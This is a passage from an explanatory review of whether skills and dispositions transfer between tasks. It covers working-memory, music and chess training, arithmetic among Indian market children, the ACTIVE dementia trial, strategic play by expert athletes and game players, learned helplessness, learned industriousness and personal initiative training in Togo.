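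*The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large synthesis, pooled 55 studies and separated two kinds of exercise. "Span" tasks require people to store a list and recall it, while "updating" tasks such as n-back require them to keep replacing what they hold. Updating training improved outcomes outside working memory by 0.12 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.19) and span training by 0.01, though the difference between the two fell just short of significance. The 0.12 does not challenge the null result, because the synthesis included studies without an active control group, and the comparable figure, in the first column of the table, is also 0.12. More strikingly, the two kinds of training did little for each other. Updating training improved span tasks by 0.18, and span training improved updating tasks by 0.05, which was indistinguishable from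 zero.

### Is music an exception?

Bigand and Tillmann (2021), in *Near and far transfer*, reanalysed the data from another meta-analysis of music lessons, published by Sala and Gobet in 2020. That meta-analysis covered 54 studies of children aged 3 to 16 and found an average effect of 0.18 overall and 0.06 in studies with active controls. Bigand and Tillmann objected that some of those controls had practised the skill being tested. In several studies, the control children did exercises on the sounds within words and then took a test of the same skill. Music lessons could show an advantage there only if their far transfer exceeded the control group's near transfer.

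Removing the 21 most lopsided comparisons raised the average to 0.21. Removing studies with no test before the training, and then seven outliers, brought it to 0.23 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.33). The effect of music was 0.26 and 0.28 in two other recent meta-analyses.

The complaint about unfair controls is a good one, but it explains little of the 0.23, since the average was already 0.18 before Bigand and Tillmann excluded any studies. Most of the disagreement is about whether to pool studies with active controls and studies without them. Bigand and Tillmann point out that the type of control group no longer made a significant difference after their exclusions (p = 0.16), but that is weak evidence that it makes no difference. Music remains the best candidate for an exception, and if the effect is real, it amounts to three or four IQ points.

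### Averages and individuals

Jaeggi has since defended working-memory training with a different argument. In *Near transfer to an unrelated N-back task mediates the effect of N-back*, Pahor, Seitz and Jaeggi (2022) argue that far transfer depends on near transfer, and that the trainees who improve at reasoning puzzles are those who improve on a version of the task they never practised.

This could be true even though the average effect is close to zero. If a quarter of trainees gained 0.2 and the rest gained nothing, the average would be 0.05, which lies inside the interval that Sala and colleagues found. But experimenters can't randomly assign who improves, only who trains. Someone who was keener or better rested at the final session would do better on both the unfamiliar n-back and the puzzles, even if neither improvement caused the other. A convincing test would identify in advance the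 people likely to benefit and compare them with similar people in an active control group.

### Years instead of hours

A more serious objection is that the training was too short. Half of the training programmes Fu and colleagues examined lasted about seven hours or less. A school year contains about a thousand hours of lessons, and schooling does raise IQ scores. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), pooled data on more than 600,000 people and estimated a gain of roughly one to five IQ points for each additional year of schooling. Cleverer children tend to stay in school longer, so Ritchie and Tucker-Drob used studies that could allow for this, for example by comparing people who left school before and after a government raised the leaving age.

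At that rate, seven hours of school would add less than a twentieth of an IQ point, which no experiment could detect. So the null results on brain training can't rule out a slow general benefit from years of hard mental work.

Schooling is a poor example of narrow practice, though. Pupils read, calculate, memorise and sit tests across a dozen subjects, and IQ tests draw directly on many of these skills. In an earlier study of Scots who took an intelligence test at 11 and again in old age, Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary found that education was associated with better scores on particular kinds of test item, but not with a rise in the general ability that all the items test. A gain in IQ score may therefore be a collection of many near transfers. Sala and colleagues argue that if years of school do only this much, a few weeks of training can hardly do more.

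### Market sums and school sums

Arithmetic is a cleaner case because people use the same operations in very different settings. In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) tested 1,436 children who sold goods in the markets of Kolkata and Delhi, most of whom also went to school. For comparison, they tested 471 pupils from schools near the Delhi markets who had no experience of selling.

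Researchers posing as customers asked each child vendor for awkward quantities of two goods, say 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15, and paid with a 200-rupee note. The child had to work out the price of each item, the total (37 rupees) and the change. Of the 201 children in Kolkata, between 95% and 98% got the total right by their second try, mostly in their heads. The researchers then said who they were and set problems from a standard Indian school test. 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit, although only 13% had left school before the end of the grade that teaches it. When a researcher read out a similar division problem, 3% solved it.

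In Delhi, the team could compare children who worked in markets with school pupils. The first three rows come from one round of testing and the last three from a later one.

| Task in Delhi | Market children | School pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Written division | 15% | 56% |
| Three sales: real for the market children, pretend for the pupils, who could use paper and take their time | 96–99% | 51–69% |
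| Five imaginary sales, paper allowed | 76% | 96% |
| Abstract subtraction and division read aloud, paper allowed | 45% | 59% |
| Sales again, with pupils now under a time limit and without paper | 85% | 10% |
| Word problem about shopping, no paper, first attempt | 36% | 1% |

In the word problem, a boy goes shopping with 200 rupees. Peas cost 100 rupees a kilogram and tomatoes 90, he buys 450 grams of the first and 200 grams of the second, and the children had to work out how much money he has left. The researchers designed it to be familiar to both groups, since pupils solve word problems at school and market children do this kind of sum at work.

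Banerjee and colleagues also tested several more mundane explanations. Paying children for correct answers made no detectable difference in either group. Encouraging market children, or starting them on market problems, did not improve their abstract subtraction, even where it left them less stressed. Hints did not help either. Suggesting that market children picture an abstract sum as a sale changed their success rate by −2 percentage points, and suggesting that they round the numbers changed it by +1. In the problem of the general and the tumour, by contrast, a hint was enough for most students to use a solution they already had. These children seem to have lacked a method that worked on the other kind of problem, rather than failing to notice that a method they knew would apply.

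Nobody assigned the children at random to markets or classrooms, and the pupils were on average a grade ahead of the market children. There was also no group of otherwise identical children who had never worked. The nearest substitute is an earlier survey of children in Delhi, 18% of whom could do the written division, against 15% of the market children. Years of mental arithmetic at work had apparently not improved the market children's written division. As for transfer from school to work, market children who were still at school did almost twice as well on abstract sums as those who had left, but no better on the shopping problem.

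Pupils applied school arithmetic to market problems better than the paper's title suggests. When they had time to use pen and paper, they solved 96% of the imaginary sales. They couldn't do several steps quickly in their heads, and many solved 24 × 8 by adding up eight 24s or making tally marks. The market children became less accurate as the imaginary sales became less familiar. 96% were right about their own goods at the usual price, 88% at a new price, 69% when a second item was added, and 61% when both items were sold in an unfamiliar unit. This gradual decline within a single trade is what one would expect if transfer depends on how much two tasks have in common.

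### Dementia and the ACTIVE trial

The best evidence for a broad and lasting benefit from narrow practice comes from ACTIVE, an American trial that began in 1998 with 2,802 people aged 65 and over. Researchers randomly assigned them to memory training, reasoning training, speed training or no training. Each course had up to ten sessions of about an hour. In speed training, participants practised finding objects on a computer screen and dividing their attention between them, as the objects appeared for shorter and shorter times. Researchers randomly selected some of those who finished their course for booster sessions one and three years later.

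Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, linked 2,021 of the participants to their medical insurance records. Within 20 years, 49% of the control group had been diagnosed with dementia, compared with 40% of those who had speed training and boosters. The hazard ratio was 0.75 (95% interval 0.59 to 0.95), meaning that at any given time the trained group's rate of diagnosis was about a quarter lower. This would be a remarkable effect for roughly 15 to 20 hours of practice, especially since avoiding dementia is so different from the trained task of spotting objects on a screen.

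There are several reasons to be cautious about this finding. None of the three trained groups as a whole differed significantly from the controls, and their hazard ratios were nearly the same (0.85 for memory, 0.87 for speed and 0.88 for reasoning). Speed training without boosters had no effect (1.01). The finding therefore rests on one of six subgroups, and if no training had any effect, chance would still produce at least one result this strong about one time in ten. The preregistration did not mention the booster analysis, which Coe and colleagues describe as an oversight, since boosters were part of the trial's design from the start. The fairest comparison is between people who finished speed training and were then randomly assigned to boosters and those who finished it and were not. It gives a hazard ratio of 0.81, with a confidence interval that just touches 1.00. The control group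 was also given no substitute activity, which leaves room for a placebo effect, although such an effect is less plausible for diagnoses made years later by unconnected doctors than for a test score. One of the 12 authors owns stock in the company that sells the training.

A ten-year follow-up had also linked speed training to less dementia (p = 0.049), but it studied the same people, so it isn't an independent replication. Gobet and Sala, writing before the 20-year result, saw no compelling evidence of far transfer in ACTIVE. Some of the trial's own researchers had similar doubts. Gross, Rebok and Boot (2019) wrote in *NOVEL FINDINGS TWO DECADES FOLLOWING COGNITIVE TRAINING* that such training usually fails to carry over to untrained abilities or everyday functioning. If the dementia result holds up, it may have more to do with keeping an ageing brain healthy than with a skill that people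 apply somewhere new, just as exercise can lower the risk of heart disease without making anyone better at an unfamiliar sport.

### General ability without general training

These findings are consistent with the existence of general ability. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and working-memory capacity predicts how well people reason, study and work. Musicians have better memories than non-musicians. As Bigand and Tillmann acknowledge, one explanation is that more able children are more likely to take up an instrument and keep playing. Sala and colleagues similarly say that people who excel in several fields learn everything faster, rather than getting their second skill from their first. A strong chess player may well be good at many other things, but taking up chess is unlikely to make a child good at them.

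The experiments therefore show that narrow practice adds at most a little to a general capacity that people already have. They provide little evidence about where that capacity comes from. Nearly all of them measure test scores in the days after training ends. A course of chess lessons could leave a child's reasoning score unchanged and still shorten the time she needs to learn another board game. Payne's formula measures that kind of saving, but these studies do not. A reasoning test taken on someone else's instructions also doesn't show whether she has become more ready to make her own plans.

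## Do expert game players stay strategic outside their own game?

Chess lessons do little for children's scores on reasoning tests, which is perhaps unsurprising because the tests are so unlike chess. Economists have looked for transfer between more similar tasks. They recruit people who compete strategically for a living, such as footballers, poker players and chess grandmasters, and give them an unfamiliar game that calls for the same kind of thinking. If strategic skill is at all general, it should help them in the new game.

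### Keeping an opponent guessing

A footballer taking a penalty has to pick a side before seeing which way the goalkeeper dives. The table shows the chance of a goal in an invented example where the goalkeeper is better at stopping shots to the right.

| | Goalkeeper dives left | Goalkeeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| **Kicker shoots left** | 60% | 90% |
| **Kicker shoots right** | 90% | 30% |

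A kicker who always shoots left will score 60% of the time once the goalkeeper notices. Shooting left half the time is no better, since the goalkeeper can then dive right every time and hold the kicker to 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%. But a kicker who shoots left two thirds of the time scores 70% whatever the goalkeeper does:

- Goalkeeper dives left: 2/3 × 60% + 1/3 × 90% = 70%
- Goalkeeper dives right: 2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 30% = 70%

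In game theory, minimax play means mixing moves in the proportions that leave an opponent nothing to exploit. No other mix guarantees a player as much. The order of the moves must also be unpredictable. A kicker who repeated "left, left, right" would have the right proportions, but the goalkeeper would soon know what was coming. Experimenters can therefore check whether players choose each move about as often as the theory requires, and whether each choice is independent of the ones before it.

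Professionals seem to choose strategically in their own sport. In studies of real penalties, kickers were equally likely to score whichever side they chose, and their earlier choices did not predict later ones. Students playing abstract games in laboratories usually choose their options in the wrong proportions.

### Footballers with cards

In *Experientia docet* (2008), Palacios-Huerta and Volij had professional footballers play a laboratory game with the same structure as a penalty kick and success rates taken from real matches. The professionals played very close to minimax, but college students did not. Both groups then played an unfamiliar game devised by Barry O'Neill, in which each player shows one of four cards. Minimax play means showing one particular card 40% of the time and each of the others 20%. The professionals' combined figures were 39.8%, 20.0%, 19.8% and 20.4%. Palacios-Huerta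 and Volij concluded that the skill had transferred from the pitch to the laboratory.

Wooders (2010), in *Does Experience Teach?*, reanalysed their data and found that the professionals' individual totals varied less than random play would produce. If players show a card with a 40% chance in each of 200 rounds, they will show it 80 times on average, but nearly three in ten of them will miss 80 by more than seven. The professionals' totals were closer to the target than this. Professionals who had shown a card too often early in the session also tended to show it too seldom later. That looks more like balancing the totals than choosing at random, and an attentive opponent could in principle exploit it. Their play was still very different from how students usually play, and the reanalysis doesn't explain how the footballers found the right proportions in a game they had never seen.

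The bigger problem came when Levitt, List and Reiley (2009) tried to repeat the result in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*. They tested 46 students, 130 poker players at the 2006 World Series of Poker, 32 people from three American professional football clubs (all but two of them squad players), and a group of bridge professionals. Poker is a particularly good test because a player who never bluffs, or always does, loses money. The poker players reported average winnings of about $120,000 a year, and 11 had won a major tournament. The bridge professionals served as a comparison because bridge gives players almost no reason to randomise.

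In a two-card game called Hide and Seek, minimax play meant choosing red 67% of the time. The students chose red 61% of the time and the poker players 56%. In both groups, more than half of the individuals deviated from the minimax proportions by more than chance would readily explain, compared with about 5% expected if everyone had played minimax. In O'Neill's four-card game, the group averages were closer to minimax, but between 20% and 45% of individuals still deviated significantly by the same test, depending on the group and the role. The footballers' average was further from minimax than the students' or the poker players', and one footballer never played one of his four cards. The bridge players also deviated from minimax.

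The two studies of footballers differed in ways that might explain their different results. The American players had 75 rounds in each role, while players in the other study had 200 rounds in one role. The Americans also played against teammates in their own locker rooms, often with no goalkeeper in the pair. Levitt and colleagues say they do not know which difference, if any, was responsible. It is also unclear how much strategic skill the Americans had to transfer. Few professionals ever take a penalty in a match, and when asked about their strategy, 44% of these players described a fixed one, such as always kicking left.

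### Chess players and a growing pile of money

Chess requires a different skill, working out what an opponent will do several moves ahead. The purest form of this skill is backward induction, which means reasoning from the end of a game back to the present move. Economists often study it with the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or pass.

| Move | Who chooses | White's payoff if the game stops here | Black's payoff |
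|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | $4 | $1 |
| 2 | Black | $2 | $8 |
| 3 | White | $16 | $4 |
| 4 | Black | $8 | $32 |
| 5 | White | $64 | $16 |
| 6 | Black | $32 | $128 |
| Nobody stops | – | $256 | $64 |

At move 6, Black gets $128 by stopping and $64 by passing, so a Black player who wants money will stop, leaving White with $32. White can foresee this at move 5 and should stop there to take $64. Black can foresee that and should stop at move 4. The same reasoning applies at each earlier move, so White should take $4 at move 1 and end the game. Almost nobody stops at move 1, and both players usually earn more as a result.

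Chess players looked like an exception. In *Field centipedes* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2009), competitors at chess tournaments played the centipede game against each other once, and 69% stopped at the first move. *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020) tabulates their data on 211 pairs. All 26 grandmasters who moved first stopped at once, as did 22 of the 29 International Masters (the next title down). Only 7.5% of students did.

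In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) followed nearly the same procedure with 206 players at two American tournaments and got the opposite result. Only 3.9% stopped at the first move, and none of the 16 grandmasters did. Of the players who reached the last move, 37% passed, although passing was certain to cost them $64.

### The Race to 100

A player who thinks ahead may still pass in the centipede game for other reasons, so the same chess players also played the Race to 100, which avoids that problem. Two players take turns adding a whole number from 1 to 10 to a running total, and whoever makes it exactly 100 wins $10. The loser gets nothing, so cooperating cannot increase the total payout.

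This game is also solved by working backward from the end. A player who brings the total to 89 will win, because the opponent can only move it to somewhere between 90 and 99, and 100 is within reach from any of those. By the same argument, a player who reaches 78 can always reach 89, and subtracting 11 each time gives the other winning totals of 67, 56, 45, 34, 23, 12 and 1. The first player can therefore win by saying "1" and then hitting every number on the list. If the players may add only 1 to 9, the second player can force a win by making 10, 20, 30 and so on.

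The two versions have the same logic, but the chess players found one much harder than the other. Levitt and colleagues counted a game as solved once a player reached a winning total and made no mistakes afterwards.

| | Adding 1 to 9 | Adding 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Winning totals | 10, 20, 30 … 90 | 1, 12, 23 … 89 |
| Games solved at the first winning total | 57.3% | 12.6% |
| Games solved only at the last one | 13.6% | 44.7% |
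| Players who solved it at their first chance | 39% | 10% |
| Grandmasters who did | 50% (of 16) | 20% (of 25) |

Anyone may notice that round numbers are worth aiming for, so some of the success in the left-hand column may not reflect backward induction. The right-hand column is the better test, and the chess players did poorly on it. Three quarters of those who could still reach 89 saw that they should, but few reasoned all the way back to the start. The experiment had no group of non-players. As a rough comparison, Levitt and colleagues mention another study in which 14% of participants solved a related game on their first move. Many chess players can evidently reason backwards in a new game, but it isn't clear that chess made them better at it.

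The order of the games also mattered. Players who had just played the 1-to-9 version solved the 1-to-10 version by its second winning total in nearly 30% of games, about twice the rate of those who played the 1-to-10 version first. Playing the centipede game beforehand seems to have hurt performance. Players made a correct opening move in 5.9% of 1-to-10 games when they had played the centipede game first, against 20.2% when the race came first. The centipede game may have made them think of cooperation, or they may simply have been tired.

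### Why experts played like everyone else

One explanation is that players know how to play but expect their opponents not to. In the centipede game, that expectation can change White's best move. White gets $4 by stopping at move 1. Passing gives $2 if Black stops next, but at least $16 if Black passes, because White can then stop. White therefore does better on average by passing if the chance that Black will pass is more than one in seven. In the American experiment, about 90% of Black players passed, and White players who passed at the first move earned $44.85 on average, compared with the $4 they would have earned by stopping.

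If the grandmasters in the earlier experiment cared only about money, they must have been very confident that their opponents would stop, although 22 of those 26 opponents held no chess title. In a laboratory follow-up, Palacios-Huerta and Volij found that students reached the backward-induction outcome ten times as often against chess players as against each other. This was presumably because the students expected chess players to act differently from fellow students, not because they had become better at logic. Different expectations could therefore lead two equally skilled groups to behave in opposite ways, which may be the best available explanation of the gap between 69% and 3.9%.

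Some players also care about more than their own winnings. A player at the last move of the centipede game doesn't have to predict what anyone else will do, and passing loses $64, so those who passed were either confused or generous. One grandmaster told the experimenters that he would have stopped against an enemy, but that his opponent was a friend he could trust. Tournament players often agree draws or prize splits in advance, so cooperating with a stranger from the same tournament may have been a habit. Fifteen players made no mistakes in either version of the Race to 100, yet none of the ten among them who moved first in the centipede game stopped at move 1, so the centipede game is a bad measure of the ability to reason backwards.

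Beliefs and generosity explain much less in the card games, because a minimax player is safe against any opponent and one player's gain is the other's loss. To rule out beliefs more directly, Levitt and colleagues had 21 poker players face a computer and told them that it would exploit any departure from correct play. The players still departed from correct play. Their mistakes cost them little, since they won 49.6% of the money in Hide and Seek and 48.5% in the four-card game, so they may have had no reason to try harder. Another 13 players had more to gain, because their computer chose at random with equal chances and anyone who noticed could beat it. They won 50.9% of the money in Hide and Seek, where the best reply would have won 75%. They did better in the four-card game, winning 57.5% out of a possible 62.5%.

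The remaining possible explanation is that the footballers did not recognise the card game's likeness to penalties. Of 12 footballers asked whether the card game reminded them of any other game, none mentioned penalties. Of 20 asked directly about penalties, 5 saw a clear likeness, 9 saw a partial one, and the other 6 had seen none before being asked. This resembles the case of the students who knew the general's story but did not think of it when they met the tumour problem. Unlike in that case, nobody tested whether a hint would have improved the footballers' play.

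Van Essen and Wooders (2013), in *Blind Stealing*, gave 34 experienced online poker players and 42 novices a tiny version of poker, with one ace and three kings, and kept the usual poker terms so that it would resemble the game the experienced players knew. In theory, the first player should bluff with a king half the time. Over the first 100 hands, the experienced players bluffed 65.5% of the time and the novices 72.5%. Over the next 100, the experienced players stayed at 65.7%, while the novices came down to 65.3%. Poker experience gave players a modest head start, even in a game designed to favour it, and the novices' average caught up within 200 hands, though they still varied more from one person to another.

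The advantage may take longer to appear when the setting is unfamiliar. In *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise*, Green, Rao and Rothschild (2016) gave experts a task with the same logic as one they were skilled at but without its usual cues, and their performance plummeted. Green and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper that the experts then improved faster than novices of similar ability. One-off games like the Race to 100 would not show this benefit.

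### What the experts brought with them

Selection may explain part of any advantage the experts showed, as with musicians and their better memories, because the experts may have been strategic before they learned the rules. This possibility weakens the positive findings, including the footballers' near-perfect card play and the poker players' head start. It also strengthens the negative findings, because those experts failed to stand out even with this likely advantage.

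Some strategic skill seems to carry over when the new game resembles the old one, but much less does when only the logic is the same. Even grandmasters can be poor at looking ahead in a game with no pieces. They can also do poorly in a game that requires both logic and a good sense of other people, in which everyone names a number and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. ChessBase's *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest* reports an average guess of 32.2, so the ideal guess was about 21. The 28 grandmasters did no better than the rest, averaging 33.0.

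These findings all concern ability. The experimenters chose the game, explained the rules, offered money for winning and waited for a move at every turn. As with the reasoning tests, the results therefore provide almost no evidence on whether disposition transfers. The closest evidence comes from Van Essen and Wooders, who obtained records of some of their participants' online games and found that those who bet aggressively online also bet aggressively in the laboratory. Their style of play carried over, whether or not it helped them win. But the laboratory game was still poker, and the players may have been aggressive by character before they ever played it.

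## Can persistence and initiative learned in one setting appear in another?

Dispositions such as persistence might transfer even when skills do not, because skills depend on the details of a task, while a habit of trying could apply to almost any task. A grandmaster may play an unfamiliar game badly, for example, but still try harder at it than most people would. Psychologists have tested this idea by teaching animals and people either that effort is useless or that it is rewarded.

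### Learning to give up

*From helplessness to controllability* gives a first-hand account of how research on giving up began by accident. Two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania gave dogs a series of shocks paired with tones. Most of the dogs later failed to learn to escape shocks in a different apparatus, even though they only had to jump over a barrier.

Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, suspected that dogs failed to escape shocks because they had been unable to control earlier ones, rather than because of the earlier shocks themselves. They strapped eight dogs into a harness and gave each one 64 shocks, which it could end by pressing a panel with its head. Eight "yoked" dogs received shocks that matched the first group's average durations, but pressing the panel did nothing. Eight more dogs never went into the harness. A day after the harness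 sessions, the dogs had ten trials in a two-sided box. In each trial, the lights dimmed and a shock came through the floor ten seconds later. A dog could prevent the shock by jumping over the barrier before it began, or end it by jumping afterward.

| Experience in the harness | Average failures to escape, out of 10 | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks the dog could end | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
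| None | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |
| Shocks the dog could not end (yoked) | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |

Seligman and Maier excluded two dogs that never learned to use the panel, which could have made the first group's results look better, although one of the two later escaped normally in the box.

In a second experiment, nine dogs had ten trials with escapable shocks in the box before going into the harness. In the harness, they pressed the useless panels more than dogs without that experience. Back in the box, they escaped about as well as dogs that had never been shocked in the harness. Another nine dogs, whose first shocks in the box were uncontrollable, gained no such protection.

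Seligman and Maier concluded that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did made a difference, and had carried this expectation into the box. They called this learned "helplessness". But both settings used electric shocks, which Seligman and Maier thought were the link between the two.

Hiroto and Seligman (1975), in *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, removed that common element in experiments with 96 students. Some students heard loud tones they could stop by pressing a button, while others heard the same tones but had a button that did nothing. Still others worked on puzzles, and the experimenter said "correct" or "incorrect" either based on their answers or in a fixed sequence regardless of what they chose. The students then had to solve anagrams or find a new way to stop a noise.

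Helplessness carried over from one type of task to the other. Students who had faced insoluble puzzles were worse at stopping the noise, and students who had heard unstoppable noise solved fewer anagrams. Insoluble puzzles at first had no significant effect on anagrams, although both are mental problems, but they did when Hiroto and Seligman repeated that experiment with four puzzles instead of three.

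Each group had only eight students. Those who had lacked control did not report trying any less than the others, so either their reports were inaccurate or something other than reduced effort made them perform worse. The students also knew that both tasks belonged to the same experiment, and Hiroto and Seligman could not say whether any helplessness lasted outside the laboratory.

How far helplessness carries over to other tasks may depend on how people explain their failures. In *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure* (1976), depressed students did much better on anagrams when they blamed earlier failures on the difficulty of the puzzles instead of their own incompetence. Students who think they are bad at solving problems have more reason to expect to fail at anagrams than students who think the earlier puzzles were too hard.

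### Passivity as the default

In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed their explanation of learned helplessness. Brain research had persuaded them that passivity is the default response to prolonged unpleasant events, and that animals must learn that they have control. As *Trauma-Informed Design of Supported Housing* summarises their view, detecting control activates brain circuits that suppress passivity and encourage action.

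On the original account, the yoked dogs transferred a lesson from the harness to the box, but on the revised account they may have learned nothing and failed in the box only because the shocks had left them temporarily passive. The revised account is supported by an earlier experiment in which dogs escaped normally when tested 48 hours after the inescapable shocks. Five of the six worst yoked dogs still failed every trial a week later, but by then they had also had a bad experience in the box itself.

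The dogs that first escaped in the box and then kept struggling in the harness are the clearer case of transferred learning. But experience of control did not always increase initiative. Dogs that could end the shocks in the harness did no better in the box than dogs that had never been in the harness. Eisenberger's *Learned Industriousness* (1992) suggests that such tests were too easy to reveal a benefit, since later experiments found one using tasks that animals learn more slowly.

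### Learning to work hard

Eisenberger's main claim is that rewarding high effort on one task increases effort on others. Rats usually take the easier of two routes to the same reward. But when rats had to press a lever nine times for each piece of food, they later ran back and forth along a runway for food at a higher rate than rats that had earned food with every press.

He found similar effects in people. On a psychiatric ward, an attendant asked depressed patients to help with chores, and thanked some of them after every chore and others only after four or five. When a psychologist later asked them to sort cards, the patients who had been thanked less often kept going longer. In another experiment, children with learning disabilities earned a reward either for every word they learned or for every four or five. Those who had to learn more words per reward later spent more of a mathematics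 test working and solved more problems. Learning to spell doesn't teach arithmetic, so a shared skill can't easily explain the result.

Eisenberger's explanation is that when hard work regularly comes just before a reward, the sensation of effort itself becomes somewhat rewarding, much as a sound does when it regularly comes before food. Psychologists call this secondary reward. The next demanding task then feels less unpleasant, even if it has nothing else in common with the first.

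Eisenberger argues against the alternative explanation that the animals learn a rule such as "keep going and food will come". His evidence is an experiment in which rats chose between pressing a lever hard for two pellets and pressing it lightly for one. They already knew both options well. After a period of earning food for every five trips along a runway, they chose the hard press more often, and the change lasted for all 12 test sessions. Since they had nothing new to learn about the levers, this looks more like a greater willingness to make an effort than a new belief about what works.

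The transfer had limits. Children who had earned points for reading accurately later produced more accurate drawings and stories, while those rewarded for reading fast wrote stories faster. Training children to wait longer for a reward did not make them choose harder work, and rewarding hard work did not make them more willing to wait. In another experiment, two people took turns giving students a picture puzzle, and one demanded five answers for each pair of pictures while the other accepted one. Students then wrote longer and better essays if the more demanding person assigned them, apparently because they had learned to work harder for that person.

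Varied practice and broad descriptions of one's own success both made the transfer broader. Students who practised three kinds of problem wrote longer and better essays than students who did the same number of problems of one kind. Children who learned to tell themselves "When I try hard, I do well in all my school work" were later more willing to do tedious work for a large reward than children who learned to say the same only about remembering pictures.

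Most of these experiments came from Eisenberger's own laboratory, so independent support is important. Five later online experiments with 1,457 people provide some. Their combined results showed that rewarding people for effort made them more likely to choose demanding work on a different task.

### Initiative in Togo

Working hard at a task someone else has set shows persistence, but not initiative or planning. The best evidence on initiative and planning comes from a trial in Lomé, Togo, reported in *Teaching personal initiative beats traditional training in boosting small business* (Campos, Frese and colleagues, 2017).

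Researchers randomly divided 1,500 small businesses into three groups of 500. They offered one group a conventional course in accounting, marketing and managing staff, and another a course in personal initiative, which taught owners to look for opportunities, set goals, make plans, use feedback and overcome obstacles. The third group received no training. Both courses had 36 hours of classes, followed by monthly visits from a trainer for four months. About 84% of the owners invited to each course took part.

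Over the next two and a half years, the initiative course raised average monthly profits by 30% compared with the control group. The conventional course raised them by 11%, which was not significantly different from zero, and the difference between the two courses was significant (p = 0.014). Owners who took the initiative course introduced more new products, and these were more often their own ideas. They also adopted almost as many standard business practices as the owners who were taught them directly. People who actively look for ways to improve may therefore learn some skills without being taught them.

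*Long-Term and Lasting Impacts of Personal Initiative Training on Entrepreneurial Success* (Campos, Frese and colleagues, 2025) followed up on the businesses after seven years. The table shows how much the initiative course added to monthly profits, in 2021 dollars.

| Owners | First two years | After seven years |
|---|---|---|
| All | $64 | $91 |
| Men | $65 | $148 |
| Women | $61 | $39 (not significant) |

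The $91 was 52% of the control group's average profit. Fewer owners in the control group answered the later survey. The owners who were hardest to reach had generally been less successful, so the missing answers probably make the benefit look smaller than it was.

The difference between men and women shows that profit is an imperfect measure of disposition. After seven years, the course still raised scores on a personal initiative questionnaire by similar small amounts for men and women (0.11 and 0.09 on a five-point scale). The women may have worked in trades with less room to grow, or spent their gains on their households, but there was not enough data to tell.

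Results elsewhere have varied. A pilot with 109 business owners in Uganda was promising, but Innovations for Poverty Action (2025), a research organisation, describes the effects in Jamaica and Ethiopia as less pronounced. In the Jamaican trial of 945 people, an intensive course in initiative had significant effects, but a course that combined initiative with conventional business skills did not. The organisation describes the effects in Togo as among the largest, so a similar course in another country would probably raise profits by less than 30%.

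### Practising self-control

The Togo course taught people what to do, whereas most self-control training relies on practice alone. The theory is that self-control is like a muscle, so overriding any impulse will strengthen it for every other purpose. Participants might brush their teeth with their non-dominant hand or avoid slang, typically for two weeks. Researchers then look for improvements in unrelated areas, such as controlling aggression or quitting smoking.

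Friese, Frankenbach and colleagues (2017), in *Does self-control training improve self-control?*, pooled 33 studies with 2,616 participants and found that training improved self-control by an average of 0.30 standard deviations (95% interval 0.17 to 0.42). Two corrections for publication bias reduced this to 0.24 and 0.13, and the interval for the second just included zero. The average was 0.37 in published studies and 0.13 in unpublished ones. It was 0.51 in studies by researchers associated with the theory that self-control works like a muscle, and 0.22 in studies by others. Training produced no improvement on tests of physical persistence (−0.06).

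In studies with active control groups, the average effect of self-control training was 0.23, compared with 0.03 for the far transfer of working-memory training. This could mean that self-control transfers better than mental skills do. But the 0.23 is not corrected for publication bias, and many of the studies measured outcomes such as mood, which participants' hopes can influence more easily than reasoning scores.

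### Further than skills, but how far?

Dispositions seem to transfer more easily than skills between tasks that have little in common. This makes sense if transfer depends on how often a learned rule applies. Few tasks require someone to correct for refraction, but almost every task becomes difficult at some point, and the learner then has to decide whether to continue.

The settings, however, were often much more alike than the tasks.

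| Study | What changed between training and test | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs in the harness and the box | Apparatus and the movement required | Electric shocks, and only a day between them |
| Students with noise and anagrams | Type of problem | The room and the experiment |
| Patients with chores and cards | The work and the person asking | The ward, and approval as the reward |
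| Business owners in Togo | From classroom to business, for up to seven years | The subject, which was how to run their own business |

In one study that Eisenberger describes, the task, the experimenter and the place all changed at once. Students who had earned rewards for pressing hard on a pad later solved anagrams faster than students who had pressed lightly, even though they were told that the anagrams belonged to a second experiment. He calls such evidence preliminary. In Togo, the effects lasted for years, but nobody tested whether the owners had also become more enterprising outside business. In all these studies, the new setting offered a familiar kind of goal, such as food, relief, approval or profit. The rats became willing to work harder for food, which is different from acquiring a larger goal.

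The rats succeeded without being taught explicitly, so explicit teaching can't explain all the successes. In Togo, both courses taught their content explicitly and took the same amount of time, so the initiative course must have done better because of what it taught. But no group there practised initiative without instruction, so the trial doesn't show whether practice alone would have been enough.

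The self-control studies come closest to testing practice alone in everyday life, and their results are weak. Friese and colleagues suggest that teaching strategies might work better, and cite another meta-analysis in which teaching self-control skills to children and adolescents improved their self-control by 0.32. That is almost the same as the uncorrected 0.30 for practice alone in adults, so it is little evidence that teaching works better.

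## What do animals carry from training into new problems and into the wild?

Nobody can explain to a monkey what an exercise is for, so whatever it carries from one problem to the next must come from practice alone. This makes animals a useful complement to the Togo trial, where owners were taught explicitly. Conservationists have also raised animals, as nobody could raise people, entirely in artificial surroundings and then released them into the wild, where a mistake can be fatal.

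### Learning sets

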